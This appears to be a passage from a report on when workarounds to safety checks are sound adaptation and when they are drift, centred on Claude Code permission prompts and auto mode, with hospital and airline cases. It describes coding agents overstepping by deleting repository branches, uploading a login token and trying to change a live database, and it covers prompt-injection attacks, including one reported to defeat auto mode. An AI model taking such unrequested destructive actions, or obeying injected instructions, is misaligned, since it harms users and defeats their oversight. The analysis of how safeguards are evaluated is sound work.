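Permission prompts give users a chance to stop an agent that takes more initiative than they intended. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes examples from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, or separate lines of work, from a remote code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change a live database. Prompts also give users a chance to stop an agent compromised by prompt injection, the danger Rehberger had in mind when he applied Vaughan's idea of normalized deviance to AI.

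Reviewing the finished code can't fully replace this check, because someone has to notice some problems before the action happens. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command can delete data, or reading a file can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code.

### Three ways round a prompt

The simplest workaround is to approve the prompt without reading it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and cites this as a sign that many of them click by reflex. The approval rate alone can't establish that, because it also depends on how many commands are dangerous. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, which is higher than the rate reported for users.

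Anthropic's earlier post gave the rate as 93%. The rise is mildly worrying, because once users have exempted their routine commands, the remaining prompts should deserve refusal more often. But newer models may propose fewer bad commands.

Another way is to give the agent standing permission. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands (text instructions to the computer) run without a prompt, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed a general-purpose tool such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can do almost anything. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one if these are percentages of all users, or about half did if they are percentages of rule-writers.

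Users can also switch the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses them, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or set Claude Code to stop prompting them about shell commands.

Not all of this counts as a workaround. Anthropic supplied these settings, so a programmer working alone who turns the prompts off is using permitted discretion, while an employee whose company requires approval is bypassing a check. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, hated approving prompts, but skipping them altogether was too dangerous for the company to allow. One engineer, Kai Zhou, began building his own substitute, which approved routine actions automatically and passed sensitive ones to a person. Anthropic's figures don't distinguish between these situations. Reflexive approval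 is easier to classify, because the prompt still appears but the person no longer reviews the action.

Users have an obvious reason to do all three, because prompts slow them down. A programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that approving prompts defeats the purpose of working faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts. But reading prompts carefully may not help much. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

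These reports all describe damage, so they can't show how often unprompted actions go wrong, but they do show that some prompts were poor safeguards even for users who read them.

### The case that attention moved

An advocate of Safety-II could say that users have stopped examining single commands in order to examine things that matter more. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts, so they are clearly not approving everything by reflex. A plan is easier to understand than a shell command, and because it covers many steps, rejecting a bad one can prevent a series of bad commands.

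Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) also found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is stopped by the user.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise the agent, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

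Programmers describe themselves similarly. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About a fifth said they approved prompts by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. However, 77% said they checked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 69% said they interrupted or redirected agents mid-task. If these answers are accurate, users save their attention for riskier prompts, like the pharmacist who read only the odd-looking doses.

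The plan figures are weaker evidence than they look. Users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design, and sending a plan back is a normal way to improve it. Users would likely reject plans more often than prompts even if they gave both equal attention.

The interruptions have other possible explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users approve each action partly because the default settings require it. The people who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, since those who disliked working with the agent probably stopped long before.

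A more serious problem is that users often interrupt agents for reasons other than safety. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The five reasons listed did not include preventing a dangerous action, although the list is not exhaustive and Anthropic used Claude to sort the interruptions. Wu and colleagues found a similar order in a survey of 203 developers. 65% said they would intervene if an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, while 34% said they would if it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

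So users seem to have shifted their attention, mainly to whether the agent is doing the right job. This probably saves them more time than the prompts did, but it gives less protection against the accidents in Anthropic's incident log, because interrupting an agent after it has deleted a database is too late.

How much this matters depends on how many actions people can't undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API appeared irreversible, based on a sample from many kinds of agent, not just Claude Code. Watching and correcting may work well for the other 99.2%. But at the 0.8% rate, an agent that took 500 actions a day would take four irreversible ones, and approval beforehand is most valuable for those.

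### The case that users emptied a safeguard

Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave their agents more autonomy took more precautions elsewhere, as would be expected if they were replacing one safeguard with another. They compared how much autonomy developers allowed in 11 activities, such as testing and planning, with how often those developers approved seven types of action without close review. More autonomy went with less scrutiny in 48 of the 77 combinations. The researchers also compared autonomy with the use of safeguards, such as restricting what the agent can reach, and found no significant relationship in any of the 110 combinations.

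Developers who read code carefully were not reliably more careful about approving actions, either. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line records of changes) were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without close review, including destructive commands.

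Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who had not (43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many incidents they hear of and how many actions they approve. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less scrutiny than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

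This looks like normalized deviance, since people know of the warning signs and carry on, but the survey describes people at one moment, and Vaughan's idea is about people taking a warning less seriously over time. A third of Salerno's respondents said they had become less careful, which is closer to what Vaughan described. Both surveys used volunteers, not random samples, and relied on self-reports. People may also be more willing to admit to skipping a prompt than a required medication check, since many programmers regard the prompts as a nuisance.

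### The planted command

To test whether users save their attention for dangerous prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, though nothing dangerous ever ran.

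Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check it had developed, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that the check allowed. The rest of the comparison follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
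| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The 13.6% is the share of testers who caught the dangerous commands, which can't be worked out from the 97% approval rate. It is strong evidence against the idea that users skim routine prompts but stop at dangerous ones, because about six in seven testers approved commands that should have stood out.

Testers caught few of the commands that the check missed. They refused six of the 116 commands it allowed, or about 5%, compared with nearly 15% of those it blocked. People and software tended to miss the same commands, as two AI models often do. Requiring approval from both for every command would have stopped 943, only six more than the check alone.

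Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop may reflect fatigue or habit, but Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to plant the command, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Fatigue probably isn't the whole problem, because even fresh testers refused only about 17%.

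### How far the result carries over

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects, so a mistake would have done them no harm. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and several interviewees said they paid less attention there. A tester who approved a destructive command may have done so, quite sensibly, because there was nothing to destroy. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and real users may go weeks without meeting a dangerous command.

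The vendor ran the experiment for Anthropic, which developed the check being compared. The published results don't include how many safe commands the testers or the check would have refused under the same conditions. This matters because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, so it was not refusing everything.

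People did much better than 13.6% in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride or answering an invitation. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these.

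They had an easier job than Anthropic's testers. They saw only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, and more than a third were worth refusing. They averaged about eight seconds per action. It was also less clear which approvals were errors, since someone might be glad to have the assistant buy an unrequested $25 lounge pass. The two catch rates aren't directly comparable, so the gap is not a precise measure, but it suggests that the number and wording of prompts affect how well people review them.

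Yan's other groups did no better. In one, a model reviewed the actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants approved 46% of those seven. In another, participants set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about four kinds of action, and blocked about 40% of the seven. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "allow" for only ten. Claude Code users write permissive rules far more readily, perhaps because they have already seen hundreds of prompts, while Yan's participants had seen none. This is only a guess, because the two populations differ in many other ways.

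Claude Code's permission prompts, as people used them, gave much less protection than their designers intended. This conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. Even if programmers working on their own projects caught three times the share of clearly dangerous commands that the testers did, they would still miss about 59% of them. The low catch rate doesn't show that every user who turned the prompts off was reckless, because turning off a check that catches so little may add little risk.

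### The automated check as the new default

Anthropic responded by changing the prescribed way of working. From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions use "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In this mode, the automated check reviews actions in place of the user, and the very broad standing permissions don't apply. If the check blocks an action, the agent tries another way or asks the user, and after repeated blocks Claude Code returns to manual approval. A user who has long ignored prompts may therefore get more scrutiny of the agent's actions than before, with fewer interruptions.

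By the experiment's figures, the change is a large improvement for the typical user. People let through 86.4% of the dangerous commands and the check let through 11%, so an agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many for the same number to get through. Some increase in attempts is likely. Vorwerck reports that Zhou usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Nobody has published how much dangerous attempts have increased, but an eightfold rise for the average user seems unlikely.

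Anthropic acknowledged in the earlier post that the check was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. At that time, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 9% to 30%. A programmer who reliably stopped 95% of such actions would have been safer with the prompts. The experiment suggests that few people are that reliable, though many probably believe they are.

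Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as an agent deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, which could account for much of the difference. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm because they include more dangerous work.

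Anthropic still advises users to do what Kunsman does and review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems. This is reasonable if people read carefully when prompts are few and stakes are high, and Yan's results and Kunsman's account give some reason to hope that they do. But the planted-command experiment provides little support for this, since even fresh testers refused only about one in six dangerous commands. No one, including Anthropic, has published data on how often programmers catch dangerous actions when reviewing their own live systems, which is where the advice applies.

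### Outside criticism and later evidence

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that constant approval doesn't produce safe behaviour and that the automated check is better, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. His main worry was still prompt injection, and he asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about it.

Those claims rested on an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. By the formula for uneventful trials, the success rate would be below about 0.4% if every attempt were independent. If the ten runs of each scenario tended to end the same way, the bound would be closer to 4%. The test is also weak evidence of how well the check itself works, because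 Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks with prompts bypassed and no check running. The bound applies only to the scenarios tested, and a real attacker can invent new ones.

Within three weeks of Anthropic's article, Rehberger reported an attack that he claimed got past auto mode 80% of the time, as relayed by Willison (2026) in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. One successful attack doesn't show that users were safer with permission prompts, since a person who approves 97% of requests might well have approved the malicious one.

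In an update dated October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on the same subscriptions, but the August figures come from Claude Code alone. Anthropic had cautioned in February that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. Someone who uses an agent to send emails or make purchases often can't do this, and a catch rate measured on shell commands may be of little use to them.

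## Criteria for telling adaptation from drift

Anthropic could measure how many dangerous commands people catch because it could plant the commands itself and pay more than 1,000 testers. Managers who learn that a pharmacist signs an AI tool's proposals without reading them rarely have such a measurement. They have to judge his habit from facts they can collect that week, such as why he does it, which other checks remain, and who would notice a mistake.

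A criterion for telling adaptation from drift should give the same answer whatever happens later. To test one, managers could ask two assessors to apply it to the same workaround, telling one that a patient died and the other that nothing went wrong. If the verdicts differ, the criterion depends on hindsight. Claims of drift often depend on hindsight too. *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) notes that after an accident, people often explain the gap between rules and reality as a drift into failure.

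A record without incidents is also a poor guide to whether a workaround is adaptation or drift. Hatch warns in *Adapt or Drift*, the outline of a 2026 conference talk on AI and resilience engineering, that organizations under sustained pressure can drift toward failure while still appearing to operate normally. Asking whether people have adapted doesn't help either, since all systems adapt, as Woods points out in *Essential Characteristics of Resilience*.

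### Local adaptation and wider goals

In a 2016 article, *Drift, adaptation, resilience and reliability*, Pettersen and Schulman distinguish local adaptation to a situation nobody could predict from local adaptation that damages an organization's larger goals for reliability and safety. Pettersen Gould, the article's first author, warns in a 2019 chapter, *Precursor Resilience in Practice*, that promoting resilience in general terms makes the two harder to tell apart.

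The chapter's example is a regional airline that serves 26 airports on Norway's remote coast. Their runways are 800 to 1,500 metres long and have few instrument landing aids, so pilots need more judgement than in most commercial flying. The airline records data from every takeoff and landing. A group of its staff noticed a relatively high number of unstable approaches and overly steep turns at several airports. None of these events was serious on its own. At three airports, the group traced them to pilots who kept adapting their approaches because the aircraft had become too large and fast for the infrastructure.

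On each landing, a pilot may have been adjusting sensibly to the runway ahead, but over many landings the adjustments were a warning sign that the aircraft and the airports no longer suited each other. A skilled adaptation can therefore also be part of a pattern that indicates drift.

The airline showed the airports' owner and the aviation authorities maps of the events instead of simply telling its pilots to stop. The three airports got new technology and revised flight procedures, and incidents of this kind then fell by 26–40%. Pettersen Gould reports no comparison with unchanged airports, so the changes may not account for the whole fall.

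Pettersen, Schulman and Engen (2016), in *Standardization of Safety and the Risk of Reliability Drift*, define reliability drift as evolving adaptations that put a system's continued reliability at risk. They argue that standardized European regulation might cause such drift at one airline by undermining the methods it uses to keep its unusual operations reliable. If so, complying with a new rule could cause drift, which means drift can't simply be the distance between practice and the rules.

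This distinction identifies what matters, but it depends on an effect that may not appear for years, so managers need signs they can look for now. Seven signs are plausible, though each is wrong in some cases.

### Purpose

Researchers often sort departures from procedure by their purpose, as Ankersø and Nielsen did when they asked pilots whether they had acted for safety or convenience. Ashraf, Peres and Sasangohar (2026), in *Towards a Worker-Centered Framework for Categorizing Procedural Adaptations*, did the same at a petrochemical company in the southern United States. They fitted cameras to the hard hats of 14 operators filling rail cars and trucks with chemicals, and compared 1,422 steps with the written procedures.

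The operators departed from procedure in 32.9% of the steps. Ashraf and colleagues discussed these departures with supervisors, procedure writers and experienced operators, and later interviewed four more operators. They settled on three categories. Routine adaptations are how everyone does the job, efficiency adaptations save time or effort, and safety adaptations add verification beyond what the procedure requires.

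By this criterion, the pharmacist who recalculates doses by hand is making a safety adaptation, and her colleague who signs proposals unread is making an efficiency adaptation at best. This seems a sensible way to sort them, but the categories depend on the reasons people gave, and nobody tested the effects. Ashraf and colleagues define efficiency adaptations as ones that maintain safety, but their only evidence of this is that the operators completed every task. Forty filling operations without an accident are compatible with an accident risk of about 7% per operation, by the formula for uneventful trials.

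A well-meant check can be worthless. For example, a pharmacist who recalculates a dose by hand won't catch a wrong weight if they copy the weight from the tool's own display. Conversely, a programmer who lets an agent run freely just to save time is probably doing no harm if the machine holds nothing of value.

Managers should still ask why operators use a workaround, because they may learn what the obstacle is. A pharmacist who says she recalculates because the tool gets weights wrong is reporting a defect in the tool.

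### Independent checks

Whether a patient comes to harm depends more directly on how a workaround affects independent checks. Berman and Wright argue that the influences that degrade an organization's work often degrade its oversight too, so oversight has to be independent of those influences or able to resist them. A check on an AI tool has the same weakness if it relies on whatever caused the tool's error.

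Suppose two checks each miss 20% of a tool's errors when tested separately. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of the errors get past both. But if both checks rely on the same faulty record, the second might miss 80% of the errors that the first missed, and 16% would get past both. The separate tests would give the same results in either case.

This criterion correctly favours a radiologist who reads a scan before looking at the AI tool's result. In the chest X-ray experiment, wrong advice made physicians less accurate, so a radiologist who sees the tool's result first may repeat its mistakes.

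To use this criterion, an organization has to record added and omitted checks separately. Ashraf and colleagues coded both as "skip", which covered about 8% of steps, so that figure doesn't show which was more common.

Even separate counts could mislead. The third pharmacist, who closely read only the odd-looking doses, dropped a required check and at first caught more errors than the rule would have. Independence makes a check potentially useful, but its value still depends on how many errors it catches. Permission prompts were independent of the agent, but the people answering them caught few of the planted commands. An added check may also do harm if someone else relaxes because of it.

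### Feedback

The Norwegian airline found its problem by comparing thousands of landings, which no single pilot could have done. Managers can therefore ask whether the operator or anyone else would learn of a mistake, and how soon.

A programmer whose agent writes faulty code may see a test fail within a minute. A doctor whose tool misses a growth may not find out for years, and may never connect the patient's illness with that examination. If both stopped checking their tools' output closely, the programmer would be much more likely to discover that this was a mistake.

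But fast feedback isn't always accurate. After the update, the third pharmacist found fewer errors even though she was missing more. Feedback can also be prompt but useless, as when it comes after an agent has deleted a live database.

People can distort feedback when managers turn it into a target. Berman and Wright describe how maintenance staff might leave a job open so that a repeat repair doesn't count as a second visit. If the hospital judged its pharmacists by how rarely they overrode the dosing tool, some might correct doses by phoning the ward instead, and the tool's record would improve even though the tool hadn't changed.

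### Severity and reversibility

Risk assessors usually consider both how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is. Anthropic's advice to review an agent's actions by hand when making high-stakes changes to live systems relies on the same idea.

Severity mainly determines how much evidence managers should demand. Three hundred uneventful occasions give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. A programmer who risks losing an hour's work could reasonably accept that bound, but a hospital that risks a patient's life couldn't. By this criterion, an agent with unrestricted permissions is far more worrying on a live system than on a temporary copy.

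However, severity doesn't separate adaptation from drift. The pharmacist's hand calculation involves drugs that can kill, but it may make their use safer. Judging each occasion separately can also hide harm that adds up. Suppose staff at an insurance company stop reviewing an AI tool's small valuations, and the tool undervalues each claim by $20. Each mistake is minor and easy to reverse, but over 50,000 claims customers lose $1 million, and few would notice the error and complain.

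### Openness

If colleagues and managers know about a workaround, they can object to it, improve it or fix the problem behind it, but often they don't know about it. According to Slater and colleagues, 53% of the pilots who reported occasional or frequent departures from procedure had been in situations where strict adherence would have reduced safety margins. Only about a third of the departures made for safety reached the airline's reporting system. Both percentages are based on small numbers, but they suggest that airlines may be missing evidence about where their procedures are wrong.

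Psych Safety's *Resilience and Precarious Success* summarizes a case study of a hospital pharmacist who mixes stable drugs a day ahead and leaves the pharmacy door ajar so he can overhear which patients are deteriorating. Because none of his arrangements has failed yet, they don't appear in any incident report. The hospital's leaders take the years without a serious event as evidence of safety, so they have no reason to plan for his departure.

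Managers might ask whether people would use an AI tool the same way if someone were watching. The pharmacist who recalculates doses probably would, but her colleague would probably start reading the proposals, which suggests he doesn't think his habit is defensible.

People may also keep a workaround secret because of how their organization treats those who admit to one, as the Australian nurses may have done. Punishing workarounds makes secrecy a less useful criterion, because people then hide good and bad ones alike.

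An open practice can still be drift. Alaska Airlines lengthened its maintenance intervals through official channels, and NASA's managers signed waivers for the damaged O-rings. A software team might likewise share a settings file that lets every agent run any command. All the programmers can see the file, but nobody objects because they all rely on it.

### Lines in the sand

Hayes (2012), in *Use of safety barriers in operational safety decision making*, studied a chemical plant, a nuclear power station and an air navigation service provider. When something abnormal happened, experienced operating staff set their own limit for that situation, a "line in the sand". They based it on the state of the safety barriers instead of working out the risk from first principles.

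In her later book, *Operational Decision-Making in High-Hazard Organizations*, Hayes presents these limits as a way to apply a team's experience to situations that rule writers may not have foreseen. The 2012 article suggests making the approach a procedure, similar to a permit to work, so that others can audit the decisions.

Suppose the hospital's dosing tool loses its connection to the laboratory and has to use old blood results. The pharmacists might keep working by telephoning the wards about each patient. They could set a rule that no dose leaves the pharmacy if the blood result is more than 24 hours old or the ward can't confirm that the patient is stable. They should agree on this rule before the queue builds up, because a tired pharmacist with 50 patients waiting has a strong incentive to choose a looser one.

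The colleague who signs proposals without reading them probably couldn't say what would make him start reading them again. That is a bad sign, and managers can check for it by asking him.

A stopping point is only as reliable as the signal it depends on. The third pharmacist might decide to resume reading every proposal if she finds more than 15 errors in a list. After the update she finds far fewer, so she never reaches her limit. People may also loosen a limit under pressure.

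### Re-examination

Berman and Wright describe how a plant's operators may come to relax a cautious limit. The operators exceed it slightly a few times, nothing happens, and someone eventually asks to change it because experience suggests it is too cautious. Berman and Wright recommend a strict process for reviewing such changes, and add that the reviewers must know why the limit existed. Otherwise the reviewers may follow the process without being able to judge the request.

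Every update to an AI tool is a reason to review the workarounds that depend on it. If a hospital had tested the third pharmacist with known errors before and after the update, it would have found that her catch rate had changed before this affected many patients. The tests would have shown that her useful habit had become harmful, even though her motive and methods stayed the same.

*The diversity of systemic safety drift* warns that the idea of drift may prompt stereotyped demands for better change management. Its analysis of five investigation reports from the Norwegian railways identified four ways infrastructure can contribute to drift, one of which is that different generations of infrastructure operate side by side. A hospital could have the same problem if two wards used different versions of the dosing tool. A pharmacist who moved between them might bring a habit that worked with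 only one version, with no update on either ward to prompt a review.

Re-examination also requires the right comparison, which NASA lacked when it judged O-ring damage against earlier damage. Berman and Wright also describe the opposite mistake, "anomalising", which means dismissing each event as a one-off. In 2013 an Airbus A320 lost an engine cowling shortly after take-off because of a badly fastened latch. Similar incidents had happened before on the same aircraft type, but nobody had considered them a flight safety issue. The hospital could avoid both mistakes by testing each version of the tool against the original limits and keeping the results together.

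### Applying the criteria together

Independence, feedback and severity help managers judge whether a workaround is safe now. Openness, a stopping point and re-examination help them judge whether anyone would notice if it stopped being safe. Purpose mostly helps them find out what the operator is trying to overcome.

Slow feedback combined with severe, irreversible harm should usually outweigh several favourable answers, so managers shouldn't simply count how many answers are favourable. Alaska Airlines had an open and official maintenance schedule, but that didn't make up for rare checks on a part whose failure could kill everyone aboard.

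The cases in the table are illustrations, and changing their details could change the verdicts. A single description can't show gradual movement, so "drift" in the last column means that the practice gives up some safety margin and that the people involved would probably not notice if they gave up more.

| Illustration | Purpose | Independent check | Would someone learn of a mistake? | Possible harm | Open? | Stopping point? | Re-examined after updates? | Verdict |
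|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculating doses by hand for kidney patients | Safety | Added, if the inputs come from the patient's record | At once, if the results differ | Severe | To colleagues only | No | No | Adaptation, but it could become useless unnoticed |
| Silencing one alert on a dialysis ward | Safety and convenience | Removed | Late or never | Severe | Yes | No | No | Undecided |
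| Asking a second model to check a dose | Safety | Added, but only partly independent | Only if the models disagree | Severe | Yes | No | No | Weak adaptation, or drift if it replaces the required check |
| Unrestricted agent permissions in a disposable environment | Convenience | Removed, though it caught little | Within minutes, from tests | Lost work, easily redone | Yes | Yes, if the environment gains access to live systems | Yes, by testing the isolation | Adaptation |
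| Unrestricted agent permissions on a live system | Convenience | Removed, though it caught little | Often too late | Lost or exposed data, sometimes irreversible | No | No | No | Drift |
| Reading a scan before seeing the AI's result | Safety | Kept independent | If the reader and the tool disagree | Missed disease | Yes | No | Yes, by reviewing disagreements | Adaptation |
| Rewording inputs until the tool agrees | Unclear | Weakened | Rarely | Wrong payments, recoverable with effort | No | Only when the tool agrees | No | Usually drift |

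The programmer has the same purpose in both environments and drops the same weak check. The disposable environment is safer because mistakes there are visible and do little harm. But someone might later add a password for a live database to save time, and people might go on calling the environment disposable. The programmer therefore needs the stopping point even though the practice is safe today.

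### Silencing an alert for one ward

The alert on the dialysis ward warns of poor kidney function, which nearly every patient there has. Silencing it looks like drift by most of the criteria, because nurses lose a check, feedback is slow, and a missed warning could be fatal. Yet patients may be safer without an alert that goes off for nearly all of them.

Suppose the tool produces 400 of these alerts a month and four of them matter, but the nurses, used to clicking past them, act on only one of the four. If the ward silenced the alert, it would lose that one useful warning each month. Patients would still gain overall if the nurses had more attention for other alerts and caught three more problems, but would lose if the nurses caught no more than before. To find out which is true, the ward would have to count how many of the other important alerts the nurses act on before and after the change.

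The hospital could also have the tool record the silenced alerts without displaying them. Each week, someone from outside the ward could compare the record with the patients' outcomes. This would restore some feedback, and the reviewer would be less likely than the ward's nurses to dismiss the alert out of annoyance.

Silencing the alert for the whole ward is still a problem because the reason for silencing it applies only to patients on dialysis. During a bed shortage, the ward might take in a man recovering from surgery whose kidneys are healthy when he arrives but fail two days later. The alert is meant for patients like him. A better rule would silence it only for patients on dialysis.

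Silencing the alert would be a reasonable adaptation to try with these changes, but otherwise the hospital should treat it as drift, even if the first few months go well.

### Rewording until the tool agrees

When a clerk rewords an insurance claim that an AI tool has refused, she may correct the tool's mistake or weaken a safeguard, and she may sincerely believe she is doing the first while doing the second. Suppose her company's tool reviews 1,000 claims, of which 900 are valid and 100 are not. On each attempt, it wrongly refuses 20% of the valid claims and wrongly approves 10% of the invalid ones. The clerk rewords every refused claim, and the tool assesses each new wording independently of earlier ones.

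After *k* wordings, the tool has approved an invalid claim at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^*k*, and a valid claim with probability 1 − 0.2^*k*. The expected results are:

| Wordings allowed | Valid claims approved | Invalid claims approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 10 |
| 2 | 864 | 19 |
| 5 | about 900 | 41 |

The first rewording gets 144 valid claims past the tool, along with nine invalid ones, a ratio of 16 to one. The next three get only about 36 more valid claims through, along with another 22 invalid ones, a ratio of less than two to one. By the fifth wording, the tool stops only 59% of invalid claims, compared with 90% at first. On these figures, a limit of one rewording would still let through most of these valid claims while keeping out most of the additional invalid ones.

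Real attempts wouldn't be independent. The tool might reject an obviously invalid claim however she worded it, so fewer would get through. But she might also learn which phrases get claims approved, and then more would get through.

What the clerk changes in a claim matters, as well as how often she resubmits it. If the tool has mistaken a burst pipe for flood damage, she can write down the mistake, correct it and resubmit the claim. If she can't say what the tool got wrong, she should pass the claim to a person. The company should also record every attempt, because a manager who sees only that a claim was approved won't know that it took five wordings.

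Managers can also ask whether a clerk who rewords refused claims ever rewords approved ones. A clerk who wants accurate decisions should sometimes suspect an approval too. One who questions only refusals corrects the tool's wrongful refusals but may add wrongful approvals.

### What the literature supports

Purpose is the most established of the seven criteria for sorting departures from procedure. Ankersø and Nielsen use it, as do Ashraf and colleagues, but their evidence is mostly about why people depart from procedure, not whether one group of departures is safer than another.

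The other criteria come from work with different aims. Hayes observed experienced staff drawing lines in the sand and proposed the practice as a way to make better decisions, not to detect drift. Berman and Wright recommend independent oversight and careful review of changes as defences for whole organizations. Support for feedback comes largely from monitoring like the Norwegian airline's, and support for openness comes from researchers who found that useful adaptations had stayed hidden. Severity and reversibility are ordinary risk assessment criteria.

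The seven questions about a single workaround, their application to AI tools, and the verdicts in the table are this report's synthesis of these ideas. None of the works behind the criteria has tested whether the full set can identify harmful workarounds in advance. Ashraf and colleagues came closest by sorting departures they observed during ordinary work, but every task succeeded, so they had no failures to compare.

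A hospital could test the criteria by having assessors who didn't know the results classify its workarounds as adaptation or drift, then planting known errors and measuring how many each practice caught. If the practices classified as drift caught as many errors as the others, the criteria would be of little use for judging whether a workaround is safe now. The hospital would have to repeat the test after several updates to find out whether the criteria also predict which workarounds get worse.

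## Whether to formalize, tolerate or suppress informal checks

Managers who are satisfied that recalculating doses by hand is adaptation and that signing proposals unread is drift may still not know what to do about either habit. They can formalize a workaround by writing it into the procedure, tolerate it by knowingly leaving it alone, or suppress it by forbidding it, supervising people more closely or changing the software to make it impossible.

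Beerepoot and van de Weerd (2018), in *Prevent, Redesign, Adopt or Ignore*, consider nearly the same options, but add redesigning the process so that nobody needs the workaround. They studied a ward of about 30 beds in a Dutch hospital and presented 12 workarounds to its team lead. One bypassed a required check. When a nurse gave certain drugs, a second nurse had to check them, but sometimes the second nurse just supplied the personal code that recorded the check. Another workaround added an informal check, with physicians reviewing a patient's home medication list an extra time when they printed it.

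The team lead did not choose to adopt any of the 12 workarounds. He said he would take no action on two, and he wanted to prevent the other ten or redesign the process around them. The physicians' extra check was among those ten. Beerepoot and van de Weerd could not verify whether he carried out his decisions.

His reluctance may be typical. In *Working Around Health Information Systems*, Beerepoot, Ouali and colleagues (2019) found that organizations generally consider a workaround unacceptable if the work requires a lot of knowledge or involves a patient. Most informal checks on an AI dosing tool meet both conditions. However, what organizations accept may differ from what is safe.

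### Two models of rules

A manager's response depends partly on what the manager thinks a rule is. *Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviewed research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and found two models. In the first, rules are fixed and comprehensive limits that management imposes on operators, and a violation is bad behaviour to suppress. In the second, rules are local routines that operators, as the experts, build from experience, and competence is largely the ability to adapt a rule to the case at hand.

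Each model has a practical weakness. Managers who hold the first model tend to write a rule once and deal with exceptions by adding more rules. Under the second, routines change without anyone writing them down, so newcomers struggle to learn them and outsiders can't tell a skilled departure from a needless one.

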